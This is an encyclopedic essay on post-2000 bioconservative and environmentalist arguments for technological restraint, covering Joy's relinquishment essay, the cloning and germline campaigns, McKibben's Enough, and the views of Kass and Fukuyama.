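# Bioconservative and environmentalist support for technological restraint after 2000

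## The 2000 call for relinquishment and the movements ready to hear it

Technological restraint means choosing not to develop or use a technology that people could have. After 2000, two sets of campaigners in North America and Europe argued for it in several fields. They were critics of human enhancement, which is the use of medicine or technology to raise healthy people's abilities rather than treat disease, and environmental groups, some of which had recently campaigned against genetically modified crops. They never formed one organisation and acted together only on some issues. Between them, they called for bans on human cloning and inherited genetic change and for a halt to some nanotechnology, and some of the same people later took positions on artificial intelligence. Meanwhile, a separate movement of AI risk advocates was organising to keep advanced AI from escaping human control or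 killing people on a vast scale. The restraint campaigners and the AI risk advocates had enough in common to make an alliance look likely, but for a long time they did not form one.

The most famous argument for restraint in those years came from outside both movements. *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy's (2000) essay for Wired magazine, proposed giving up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy was chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had developed an early version of the Unix operating system. The essay received much of its attention because of his position. The reporter John Markoff (2000) noted when it appeared that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

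### Joy's argument

Joy dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he came to expect machines with enough computing power for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He began to reconsider genetics and nanotechnology too.

He argued that the three fields share self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but an engineered organism, a molecule-sized machine or a robot might copy itself. He feared that genetics could produce a plague designed to kill selectively, and that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", tiny self-copying machines that outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere. He also feared that robots able to produce evolved copies of themselves would displace their makers.

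He also thought that the newer technologies would let a small group or a single person cause mass destruction, because they would require little beyond knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials, closely guarded information and large installations. Companies were also doing most of the development, so there was no single military programme for a government to cancel.

Joy considered two ways to escape the dangers and rejected both. Emigration into space would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might well take the same problems with them. He thought defensive shields were about as dangerous as the threats. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system of protective nanomachines, and Joy answered that it might attack the biosphere. That left relinquishment, his term for choosing not to develop certain dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain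 kinds of knowledge".

Joy cited as precedents the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. These give his proposal less support than it needed, because they involved governments giving up their own weapons, whereas Joy conceded that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses. Enforcement would require inspections like those for biological weapons on an untried scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, as well as a code of ethics for scientists and a willingness to blow the whistle. He did not specify which experiments should stop, for how long, or who would decide. He wrote that people would have to agree on what they wanted before they could understand what to give up. In a telephone interview with Markoff, Joy doubted that anyone could rein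 in these advances in the commercial world.

Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people have always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually by claiming that the next generation of it is really different. This is a fair point about the record of such predictions, but it does not address the claim about self-replication, which would have to be judged on the biology and the engineering.

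Joy shared some of the campaigners' concerns. He cited an editorial by Amory and Hunter Lovins on the ecological dangers of genetically modified crops, and he warned that splitting humanity into several unequal species would threaten the equality on which democracy rests. But he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and his own main concern about genetics, which he described as narrower than theirs, was an engineered plague.

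### The critics of cloning and inherited genetic change

Opposition to redesigning human beings predated Joy's essay but was limited. In 1983, 58 religious leaders signed a letter to the US Congress that compared genetic engineering of the human germline to the threat of nuclear extinction. Germline engineering, now called heritable genome editing, changes the genes of eggs, sperm or very early embryos, and these changes pass to all later generations. In *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Humans* (2000), Richard Hayes still found "no social or political movement" on the subject. Hayes, a former assistant political director of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, was trying to start one from a small San Francisco group called the Exploratory Initiative on the New Human Genetic Technologies.

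Its opponents were better organised. In March 1998 nearly 1,000 people attended a symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, on engineering the human germline. By Hayes's account, every speaker was in favour of it. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver had described a future in which a genetically enriched tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", would run the economy and eventually become a separate species. The Extropy Institute in Los Angeles brought together transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond present limits. Hayes reported that its 1999 conference included strategy sessions on political organising and talking to the press.

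Hayes wanted worldwide bans on altering the genes that people pass on to their children and on cloning to produce a child. He did not object to gene therapy on, say, a patient's lung cells. Supporters of germline engineering argued that it would spare families from inherited disease. Hayes answered that couples could already screen embryos and implant only the healthy ones, so the new technique was necessary only for enhancement. Not everyone who worried about the technology wanted a ban. *Designer People*, published in the environmental magazine *E*, set Hayes's warnings beside a report from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose co-author Mark Frankel wanted no human trials until the techniques met agreed standards of safety and efficacy. The report favored public dialogue over prohibition.

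Hayes thought few people had organised because the science was too new, the prospect was too fantastical, and the public associated genetics with cures. He also saw a political difficulty. Libertarians on the right could accept genetic modification as a property right, and those on the left could accept it as a personal right. Communitarians on both sides tended to oppose it, mostly for religious reasons on the right and for the sake of dignity, equality and solidarity on the left. Their opponents later called both groups bioconservatives, meaning people of the left or right who oppose altering human nature by technology. Not everyone given this label accepts it, and it fits awkwardly on people like Hayes's colleague Marcy Darnovsky. Her *The New Eugenics* (2000) attacked the idea of a consumer market in genetic "improvements" for children. The environmental writer Bill McKibben brought a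 related case to a wider public in his 2003 book *Enough*.

Critics in Europe had less to do because governments had acted first. Hayes noted that France and Germany had already banned germline engineering and human cloning. The Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine allows changes to the human genome only if they are not intended to modify the genome of descendants, according to the extracts in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*.

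### The environmental groups and the older critics of technology

Unlike Hayes, environmental campaigners had members, money, recent success and a principle that they could apply to almost any new product. The precautionary principle holds that governments should act to prevent serious harm before it is scientifically certain. Many versions also require the developer to prove safety. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened a meeting at the Wingspread conference centre, where 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, including a Greenpeace representative, agreed on a version of this stronger kind. The statement, reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and calls for a democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

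Precaution applies to an activity or a product, which may go ahead once its developers have answered the doubts about it. Relinquishment goes further and covers knowledge as well, because Joy believed that an idea cannot be withdrawn once it is known.

European governments had already invoked precaution against genetically modified crops. According to the environmental news service edie, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared in June 1999 that they would block all new authorisations until the European Union had rules for labelling genetically modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Six more governments promised their own precautionary approach, and Greenpeace welcomed the result.

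The campaign in the United States was broader but achieved less. According to Salon's *Techno-dystopia* (2000), a coalition of about 80 nonprofits called the Turning Point Project spent $1 million on advertisements against genetic engineering, economic globalisation, industrial agriculture and what it called "technomania". The Rainforest Action Network lent its name to advertisements about computers in schools. Jerry Mander, who wrote much of the copy, had been attacking television since the 1970s and thought society should assume technology guilty until proven innocent.

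One of these advertisements, on "techno-utopianism", drew directly on Joy. Bryan Bruns quoted the passages in *Alarms about Techno-Utopianism*, a note for Drexler's Foresight Institute. The advertisers cited Joy's fears about nanotechnology, counted him among the few major scientists to criticise it openly, and called relinquishment a good start. They also asked, as Joy had not, for public participation, full disclosure and referenda on every technological development "beyond a certain scale". Within months of the essay, these campaigners were using it to support a demand for democratic control that Mander and his allies had reached independently. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), then a transhumanist and later a founder of AI risk advocacy, thought they were the first anti-technology organisation to target the Singularity, the expected arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

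The press called Mander and like-minded writers "Neo-Luddites", after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. Some adopted the name and others had it imposed on them, as MIT Technology Review observed. In February 2001 they met anti-globalisation protesters at a teach-in in New York that reportedly drew 1,400 people. The fullest account is *Rage Against the Machines*, published in Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the movement. *Rage Against the Machines* reports that Martin Teitel, who directed the Council for Responsible Genetics, was asked how a scientist could prove a crop safe if the precautionary principle forbade field trials. Teitel answered that in that case "they don't get to do it period", and added that it was politically safer to talk about safety than to say he wanted to shut the science down. Not every supporter of precaution intended a ban, but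 a burden of proof that nobody can meet has the same effect.

People moved between the crop campaigns and the genetics campaigns independently of Joy. The 1983 letter on the germline came through the Foundation on Economic Trends, whose head, Jeremy Rifkin, spoke at the 2001 teach-in. Hayes came from the Sierra Club. In November 2000 a network against modified crops, now GMWatch, added a section on human genetics to its website that featured an article by Darnovsky.

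Nanotechnology was different because in 2000 it had critics but hardly any campaign against it. In *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, Laurent and Petit (2005) found it odd that pioneers such as Drexler and Joy had raised the alarm before the public was paying attention. The ETC Group called for a halt in January 2003.

### Bans and moratoriums

Policies on human cloning illustrate the difference between a ban and a moratorium. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult, in February 1997, European and American officials both wanted to prevent anyone from cloning a child. The Council of Europe's *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (1998) bans human cloning with no expiry date, although a country may withdraw from the treaty at about three months' notice. In the United States, the National Bioethics Advisory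 Commission's *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) proposed a moratorium, which is a halt that lasts for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The proposed federal law would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

The commissioners chose a temporary halt because they agreed that cloning a child was unsafe at the time, but thought the objections about family life, individuality and social values needed a longer public debate. Hope Shand, research director of RAFI (later the ETC Group), dismissed the proposal, saying "A five year ban is no ban at all." She argued that the technique would take at least five years to become usable, so the law would expire just as it began to matter. RAFI also complained that the commission would leave private laboratories free to clone human embryos for research.

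As Shand had pointed out, a halt with a fixed end date achieves little if it ends before the technology is ready. A halt that lasts until certain conditions are met avoids that problem, but nobody can say how long it will last. Greenpeace's Benedikt Haerlin expected the European freeze on modified crops to keep new ones out for one and a half to two years. At the end of 2000, the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that governments wanted to see further legal proposals before they would consider lifting it, according to a report on GMWatch's website. The freeze did not end until 2004, when new labelling and traceability rules came in, according to Greens/EFA's *No GMOs in our fields or on our tables*.

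### Comparing the campaigns

Joy, the critics of enhancement and the environmental groups said similar things within a few years of one another, but this does not by itself show influence. Two movements count as connected here if they ran joint campaigns, if they shared signatories, staff or funders, or if one took arguments from the other. The Turning Point advertisers were connected to Joy by this standard, since they named him and took up his proposal. Hayes, writing in the same year about one of Joy's three technologies, did not mention him.

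Six questions make the later campaigns comparable:

- What did the campaigners want to stop: a line of research, a product or a particular use?
- For how long, and what would end the halt?
- On what grounds? A fear of accidents leads to different demands from a belief that something is wrong however safe it becomes.
- What, if anything, did they take from Joy?
- What did they say about AI, which Joy had treated as one danger among three?
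- What came of it?

Claims about outcomes need the most care, because a halt that follows a campaign may have other causes. Greenpeace had been pressing for action before European governments froze approvals of genetically modified crops, but Europeans had also just lived through mad cow disease in Britain and dioxin-contaminated food in Belgium. A news report on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy attributed the politicians' decision to public fears that followed those scandals.

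## Bill McKibben's "Enough" and the argument for stopping at human limits

Bill McKibben published *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* in April 2003, three years after Joy's essay. He was best known for *The End of Nature* (1989), an early book on global warming for general readers. In a Salon interview, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), he said he was interested in "threshold issues", where everything changes once people pass a certain point. He counted nuclear weapons as the first, climate change as the second, and whether people would alter the genes they pass on as the next.

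McKibben was specific about genetics, whereas Joy had left open which research should stop. McKibben wanted no heritable changes to human embryos and no cloned children, but he accepted somatic gene therapy, which treats a patient without affecting the patient's descendants. He also accepted screening embryos for grave illnesses such as cystic fibrosis. He was less specific about nanotechnology and robotics, objecting more to the machines that enthusiasts predicted than to anything in a laboratory in 2003.

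McKibben opposed heritable enhancement because he believed people find meaning by striving against their limits. Children whose parents had bought their talents, he argued, could never be sure which efforts were their own, and they would have no say in the choice. He expected parents to buy the talents anyway, for fear of leaving a child behind. But nobody had yet done it, so he thought people could still decide not to.

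### The marathon

McKibben opens the book with a marathon he ran in Ottawa at 41. He had trained for months to finish in three hours and 20 minutes, fast enough to qualify for the Boston marathon. In *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, an extract printed in the Guardian, McKibben (2003) recalls that by about mile 23 he knew his training had worked but would not be enough to get him to the finish. The rest of the race was mostly a test of will. He finished in 3:19:46. In The Texas Observer's *The End of Genetic Innocence*, James McWilliams quotes McKibben as saying that he gained "a clearer sense of myself, of my power and my frailty".

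McKibben then imagines the same race if his parents had given him genes for extra red blood cells. He would feel strong at mile 23 but could not tell whether to credit his training and character or his genes. He might run faster, but he would learn less about himself.

This mattered so much to McKibben because he thought people had few other sources of meaning left. In his account, as Talbott (2003) summarises it in *Me and My Double Helixes*, cars had loosened people from their communities, television had isolated them from their neighbours, and mass divorce had made families less certain. Only the individual remained, and genetic engineering would be "one liberation too many".

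In Reason's *Enough Already*, Ronald Bailey replied that ropes and pitons do not spoil a rock climb, and that a climber with better genes would simply look for harder rock. He is right that effort would remain. An engineered runner would still suffer at mile 23, though she would get there sooner. McKibben's marathon example therefore supports only the claim that she would not know how much of the credit to take, which is narrower than the claim he needed.

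### Whether purchased genes make a robot

McKibben extended that doubt beyond sport. In *Enough*, he imagined a girl of 16 who feels happy without knowing why. She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome may be raising her serotonin. If her parents had also paid for more intelligence, he wrote, "She won't be sure if even the questions are hers." He made the same argument about a minister's son with genes for piety. If the boy could not doubt his faith, it would not be faith, and he would be "for all intents and purposes, a robot".

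Critics who agreed on little else rejected this step. Stephen Talbott, who edited a newsletter on technology and human responsibility, thought the genetic engineers were promising a disaster, but he also thought McKibben's argument was self-defeating. If a purchased gene turns a child into an automaton, he argued, so does an inherited one, since nobody can rebel against the protein either gene produces. Chessa (2004), reviewing the book in the Journal of Medical Ethics, made a similar argument about psychology. A gifted pianist could already worry that her genes deserve the praise. People know that genes influence them and seem to bear it well enough, so it is unclear why engineered people would suffer more. Bailey disputed the biology, pointing out that identical twins share all their genes, yet by his figures their intelligence, personality and weight correlate at only 60 to 70 percent.

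These objections leave McKibben with a dilemma. If genes fix character, ordinary children are robots too, but if genes influence it only weakly, engineered children are not robots and their parents have bought less than they hoped. He hedged a little, writing that engineering would make a child an automaton "to one degree or another" and allowing that genes probably do not work as simply as the standard models had it. He still insisted that genes matter a lot, citing estimates that heredity explains half or more of the variation in human intelligence. But those estimates describe differences across a population, so they cannot be used to determine where one girl's good mood came from.

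McKibben could have given a better answer: the parents' intention makes the difference. A runner whose parents paid for her genes knows that they wanted a runner and may be waiting for results, while a runner with lucky genes owes them to nobody. Chessa thought that McKibben had made this argument possible without developing it. He came closest in *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, an exchange of letters with Bailey, where he wrote, "In the deepest sense, this technology is about power." If he had rested his case there, he could have left out the robots. He would also have had to drop the claim that engineered lives lack meaning, and say only that they begin under somebody else's plan, as some lives already do to a lesser degree.

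### Consent

McKibben called genetic engineering and related technologies "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", because parents and companies would make all the choices and the child would have to live with them. He addressed this argument to libertarians and expected it to persuade them eventually.

Bailey replied that nobody consents to being born, or to the genes that chance provides. Some opponents of enhancement agreed. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposed enhancement for other reasons, wrote in The Atlantic (2004) that the consent argument wrongly implies that children choose their own traits when no parent designs them.

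McKibben's point about reversibility is stronger. In his reply to Bailey, he granted that Prozac is a blessing but argued that a patient can stop taking it, while a child with altered serotonin genes could not stop producing serotonin. Some researchers had proposed genetic on-off switches, but McKibben quoted the biologist Leroy Hood, who had told a conference that it would not be possible to make all the more complicated traits reversible. Upbringing also shapes children without their consent, but they can react against it.

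Bailey proposed testing instead whether a reasonable person would consent to the trait. He thought another 20 IQ points would pass, as would protection from colon cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The test works well for illness but badly for some of the changes McKibben feared most. In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben (2003) quotes Gregory Stock, an advocate of germline engineering at UCLA, who imagined that devout parents might want a child "even more religious and resistant to temptation". It is hard to presume that anyone would consent to that. Bailey also insisted that no government agency should ever control the technology, which would leave parents to hold themselves to the test.

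### The competition among parents

McKibben did not think most parents would start out wanting to engineer their children. "Once the game is under way," he warned, "there won't be moral decisions, only strategic ones." Gessert, who quotes the line in a review for the arts journal Leonardo, describes an arms race in which parents must engineer their children or seem to neglect them. In The New York Review of Books, the novelist Margaret Atwood imagined each of these children becoming as out of date as last year's car before turning 21.

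Economists call this kind of situation a collective-action problem, because choices that make sense for each family leave all of them worse off. Two families are enough to show how it works, with invented numbers. Their children will compete for the same university place. Enhancement costs a family 4, which covers the money, the medical risk and whatever loss of meaning McKibben is right about. If only one child has it, that child gains a lead worth 10 and the other loses 10. If both have it, neither leads. The first family's results are then:

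| | Second family refrains | Second family enhances |
|---|---|---|
| First family refrains | 0 | −10 |
| First family enhances | +6 | −4 |

The first family does better by enhancing, whatever the second family does. If the second refrains, the first gets 6 instead of 0, and if the second enhances, the first gets −4 instead of −10. The second family reasons in the same way, so both enhance and end up at −4, although each would have preferred the 0 they started with. When a better set of genes comes on the market a few years later, the next parents face the same choice and buy it too.

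This gives McKibben a good reply to Bailey, who suggested that people who dislike enhancement should refuse it for themselves, as the Amish refuse many machines, and let others choose. A family that refuses alone ends up at −10. Parents would join the competition if they merely believed the enhancements worked, even if genes did not fix character.

The strength of McKibben's argument depends on what parents are buying. A few extra inches of height help a child mainly when other children are shorter, but a child who never gets colon cancer benefits whatever the neighbours do. Suppose that enhancement also brings each child a benefit of 6 unrelated to rank. If both families enhance, each now ends up at +2, and neither is trapped. Call this independent benefit *g*, the lead *b* and the cost *c*. The families are trapped only when *g* < *c* < *g* + *b*. McKibben's argument is therefore strong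 for height and weak for disease resistance. Intelligence falls somewhere between, because it helps people beat their rivals and also make discoveries that everyone can use. Bailey in effect bet that *g* would be large and that prices would fall. The earlier dispute about meaning affects *c*, because if engineered children would live much as other people do, the cost is smaller than McKibben thought.

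A law can release families from the trap by penalizing enhancement. In the first example, a family gains 6 by enhancing, whatever the other does, so an expected penalty of more than 6 would keep both at 0. Lee Silver, who had predicted the "GenRich", thought enforcement would be draconian or impossible, although he conceded that individual choices could produce a race that nobody wins. Norgaard (2004), in *Posthuman Enough?*, also expected enforcement to be difficult, since any of thousands of small laboratories could do the work. But he pointed out that murder is also easy to commit, and governments still forbid it and punish it severely.

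Countries are a harder case than families. Norgaard feared that governments would enter the same race and thought a global agreement was needed, though no authority could enforce one the way a state enforces its own laws. The PopMatters reviewer of *Enough* predicted that American politicians would drop their objections once a foreign country threatened to breed marines with built-in night vision.

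### Where to draw the line

McKibben drew his line at heritable change rather than enhancement because he saw "no obvious line between repair and improvement". He had lost a childhood friend, Kathy, to cystic fibrosis, and he feared that engineers who began by repairing lungs like hers would go on to adjust tempers and brains. Salon's review *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003) objected that societies already draw such lines, as when the law treats an abortion at three months differently from one at eight.

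McKibben relied on such a line himself. He wanted to keep embryo screening for truly tragic diseases, but it too can drift from fatal illnesses towards minor flaws. He could reasonably answer that screening only selects among embryos that a couple has already made, so less can go wrong if clinics become lax. But that answer concerns the size of the risk and does not give him a threshold that everyone can recognise.

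McKibben's ban would have no expiry date, though he did not think it should bind people forever. In an April 2003 profile in Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, he said that if people thought it through and decided democratically to have engineered children, "that will be all right", even though he considered it the worst idea there ever was. Eric Lander, a leader of the project to decode the human genome, had suggested something similar in 2000. According to The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, Lander wanted an absolute ban on germline gene therapy that society would have to repeal before anyone tried it. Lander's ban would stay in force if no one acted, unlike the one in the American cloning proposal of 1997.

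### What McKibben took from Joy

Of the later campaigners, McKibben has one of the most direct links to Joy. Joy's essay both inspired and alarmed McKibben, according to the Seven Days profile, and he took from it the grouping of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics and the warning about self-replication. In a comment that the book site 2think reproduces in *Bill McKibben*, Joy wrote that the three technologies "clearly threaten our civilization and even our species" and called *Enough* a must-read for anyone who cares about the future.

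The theme of sufficiency also fitted McKibben's earlier writing, which included a book arguing for smaller families. In October 2000, six months after Joy's essay, he was due to open a Harvard seminar on environmental values with a talk called "How Much is Enough?", according to a notice that Jason (2000) forwarded to an MIT mailing list. For genetics, he relied heavily on advocates of the technology, such as Silver, Stock and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

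McKibben also changed Joy's argument, which was mainly about accidents and malice, by worrying more about what would happen if everything went well. *More Than Enough*, his May 2003 article for the Ecologist, asks readers to assume that nanotechnology succeeds and that the safeguards hold. Enthusiasts expected "universal assemblers", machines that would take matter apart and rebuild it atom by atom, so that an owner could put in dirt and take out a steak. McKibben thought this would abolish the work of survival and much of the meaning of life with it. Better safety engineering might have satisfied Joy, but it would not have met this objection. McKibben contrasted the assemblers with a neighbour who grew organic potatoes and spent the year working out when to plant, water and pick them, and who seemed to him deeply happy, though not rich. The example extends his marathon argument from one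 runner to a whole economy.

### Nanotechnology and intelligent machines

In *Enough*, McKibben compared the nanomaterials of the day to somatic gene therapy and called the assembler "the mechanical equivalent of germline engineering". The comparison annoyed people who worked in the field. *McKibben misses opportunity by focusing on nonexistent 'bots'* (2004), a review in Semiconductor Digest, pointed out that scientists had altered the germline of animals, whereas nobody had built an assembler and many researchers dismissed the idea. McKibben did not tell his readers this, or mention the nanofibre scaffolds that a team at Northwestern University was developing to help repair damaged spinal cords.

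The criticism is fair. McKibben also concentrated on assemblers and overlooked the possible toxicity of materials that companies were already making, which was a more immediate reason for caution. Giving up a machine that cannot exist achieves nothing, though he could reply that his argument was conditional and that no one loses by it. His treatment of assemblers may also make a sceptical reader doubt the better-informed chapter on genetics. Ralph Brave, who reviewed the book sympathetically in The Nation, found mistakes in that chapter too and expected opponents to enjoy them.

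McKibben gave robotics and AI about ten pages. According to Oregon State University's study guide *Thinking Critically About Technology*, he discussed the predictions of Kurzweil and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov's fear of the computer Deep Blue. He foresaw machines that would outdo the human brain and replace people. Steven Martinovich, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Please, sir, could I have less?*, was not convinced, and the reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *Enough* was reassured that AI was nowhere near a match for the brain. That was true in 2003, but it is much less reassuring now. McKibben's proposal for these machines was also vague. Gessert reports that McKibben drew the line at their "world-destroying potentialities", which a legislator would find much harder to define than a change to an embryo. McKibben wrote about AI again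 in 2023 and 2026.

### Whether people have enough science

The physicist Richard Jones shared McKibben's dislike of plans to replace humanity with something better. In *Not Enough (Yet)*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he said he was surprised by how much of *Enough* he agreed with. He disagreed with its claim that people already have the technology they need.

Jones's main example was artificial nitrogen fertiliser. Using figures from the scientist Vaclav Smil, he reported that farming without it could feed only 40 percent of the world's population on average diets, or 50 percent if everyone ate frugally. But making the fertiliser uses a lot of fossil fuel, and its run-off damages ecosystems. People therefore can neither give it up nor safely keep using it as it is. Jones thought they would need cleaner energy, clean water and better medicine, and expected nanotechnology to help with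 all three.

McKibben had a partial answer to Jones's objection. When he asked people to declare that they had enough, he meant people in the West. He also wrote that curing the sick and feeding the hungry lay within present powers or within the "steady, foreseeable, noncontroversial progress of science and medicine". He could therefore welcome a better water filter and still reject the assembler. But nobody knows beforehand which research will remain uncontroversial, and general techniques for controlling matter at a very small scale might help produce both the filter and the assembler. The objection counts more against the book's title than against its main proposal, since a ban on engineering children would not stop anyone from improving fertiliser.

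### Can a society refuse a technology?

Many of McKibben's opponents believed that nobody could stop these technologies. He answered with examples of people giving up technology. In the fifteenth century, China's rulers abandoned the largest fleet in the world. In the seventeenth, by McKibben's account, Japan outlawed firearms and kept them out for two centuries. The Amish still judge each new device by what it would do to their community.

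Japan is a good test because guns, like enhancements, are worth most to people whose rivals lack them. McKibben wrote that the samurai thought guns crude, since any peasant could use one. Bailey replied that the peasants had not relinquished firearms; "their masters did it for them", and the masters had every reason to want them disarmed. A second weakness of the example is that Japan could escape an arms race because one government had defeated its domestic rivals and could punish anyone who cheated, while foreign powers mostly left the country alone. Japan rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. Even if McKibben has the history right, it shows that a country can do without a useful technology for generations when a strong ruler faces no outside competition. Supporters of a worldwide ban on germline engineering would have to enforce it without either advantage.

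McKibben knew the comparison was imperfect. Martinovich notes that McKibben admits only authoritarian governments have had even modest success in holding back progress. The Amish are a better example in this respect because they choose for themselves, but they have never needed the rest of the United States to join them.

McKibben did point to one real advantage that China, Japan and the Amish had lacked, which was that the technologies he opposed did not exist yet. He told Salon that to deal with climate change people would have to remake the whole basis of the economy, whereas nobody yet depended on engineered children. McWilliams still wondered whether American companies would give up a profit because it was the right thing to do, since the three earlier societies had made their choices outside modern capitalism.

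McKibben's most useful examples came from his own movement. In *Design-a-kid* he recalled that John Muir, the founder of the Sierra Club, had failed to stop a dam in California's Hetch Hetchy valley, but that David Brower had later kept one out of the Grand Canyon. In 1999 the US interior secretary set off the demolition of the Edwards Dam in Maine, the first working hydroelectric dam the country had deliberately destroyed. Campaigners in these cases pressured an elected government and sometimes won, which is the kind of politics McKibben wanted. But a dam is easier to stop than a laboratory technique, because everyone can see it and a country that gives one up need not worry about what other countries are building.

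### The readers McKibben wanted

McKibben hoped above all to persuade progressives. In *Why environmentalists should be concerned*, he tells them that human genetic engineering may become "the single greatest battle environmentalists have ever fought", and calls germline changes an almost preposterous override of the precautionary principle. When Salon asked about conservative opponents of cloning, he said that he did not mean to promote alliances with them, and he named Greenpeace and the women's health advocate Judy Norsigian among his allies. Even so, his web page for *Enough* quotes praise from the conservative magazine The Weekly Standard, as well as from the biologist E. O. Wilson.

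The book attracted many reviews within months. Its effect on policy is hard to separate from that of the campaign against human cloning, which McKibben also supported. Norgaard thought it deserved to be the new century's equivalent of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. But Carson had written about chemicals that farmers were already spraying, while McKibben was asking people to organise against designer babies. Natalie Angier, reviewing the book for the New York Times, doubted that anyone was close to producing one.

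## Philosophers and lawyers who argued for limits on human enhancement

McKibben's case for a ban depended largely on what makes a life meaningful, which liberal governments usually leave their citizens to decide. At about the same time, several academics were looking for reasons that a legislature could act on. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001. Michael Sandel and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama were also members. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the health lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi worked outside the council.

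These philosophers and lawyers all wanted to keep medicine and were uneasy about parents designing their children. They disagreed about why, and their reasons determine what else would have to stop and whether the halt could ever end.

### Repugnance and dignity

Kass (1998) began with cloning. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, first published in The New Republic a few months after the announcement of Dolly, he argued that people's horror at the idea of cloning a child was evidence against it. In such cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, and eating human flesh. Few people can fully explain why these are wrong, and nobody discounts their revulsion for that reason. Econlib (2009) noted that this general ethical position has consequences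 well beyond cloning.

Kass also argued, according to the outline for students in Pecorino's *Reproduction* (2002), that cloning confuses the child's sense of who it is, turns procreation into manufacture and encourages parents to treat children as property. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, which he submitted to Congress with his testimony for a cloning ban, he opposed making cloned embryos even for research. He thought that once laboratories had them, "the eugenic revolution will have begun".

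Critics called Kass's appeal to repugnance the "yuck factor". BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* summarises their complaint that disgust evolved to protect people from things like spiders and that governments should not base policy on it. Many people also once felt disgust at interracial marriage. Kass had conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that used to repel them. But he then needed a way to tell wise repugnance from foolish repugnance, and any reason that did so, such as harm to the child, could support the ban by itself. Repugnance can at most make people stop and look for a reason, which justifies a pause better than a permanent ban.

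The Council also relied on the idea of human dignity, which it put in the title of its 2002 report on cloning. In December 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in the British Medical Journal that dignity was a useless concept. She argued that in medical ethics it means either respect for persons and their choices, which doctors already owe their patients, or nothing definite. She complained that the Council's cloning report kept using the word without giving any test for when someone had violated dignity.

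Kass had partly answered this objection in an earlier book, where he discussed *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that breeds and drugs its citizens into contentment. He called them "happy slaves with a slavish happiness". Most of them take the drug gladly, so it is hard to explain what has gone wrong using a rule about respecting choices. Dignity is a name for what is missing, but neither the word nor the novel would give an official much help in deciding whether a memory drug violated it.

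In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics tried to be more exact about what enhancement might damage. The report covered the use of biotechnology on healthy people, from choosing children's traits to slowing ageing and brightening moods, and ended with four "essential sources of concern". The first was hubris towards what nature has given, and the second was the use of means that bypass a person's own activity, which is close to McKibben's worry about the marathon. The other two were damage to people's identity and individuality, and the pursuit of narrow goals at the expense of a full life.

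The Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity found *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, odd for a government body because it ran to more than 300 pages, was mostly philosophy, and made no policy recommendations. The Council wrote in the preface that not every member shared every concern. The report therefore gave opponents of enhancement a vocabulary, but no proposals that Congress could have enacted.

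### Human nature as the basis of equal rights

Fukuyama was more willing to propose laws. In 1989 he had argued that history, in the sense of progress from one political system to another, had ended with liberal democracy. He later decided that the only irrefutable criticism of this argument was that history could not end while science continued. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) worked out what that might mean for biotechnology.

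Fukuyama started from the fact that democracies give people equal rights even though they differ in looks, wealth, talent and much else. He inferred that people must share some essential quality, which he called Factor X. Christians can say that it comes from God. Immanuel Kant located it in free moral choice, but his version requires a freedom outside ordinary cause and effect, which most scientists do not believe in. Fukuyama concluded that Factor X is the combination of reason, language, sociability, moral choice and emotion that the human genetic endowment makes possible, rather than any single trait.

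Fukuyama argued that biotechnology threatens this in two ways. First, it could flatten human nature, because medicine is always under pressure to relieve suffering, and courage and sympathy depend on some suffering. He expected drugs to do this long before genetic engineering, and thought Prozac and Ritalin had already started. Second, it could divide people. At present, rich parents may have children with little talent, since everyone is subject to the same genetic lottery. If rich parents could buy good genes, their children might come to think they deserved their success and feel less sympathy for everybody else. Fukuyama thought this was one of the few things over which people in comfortable democracies might take up guns.

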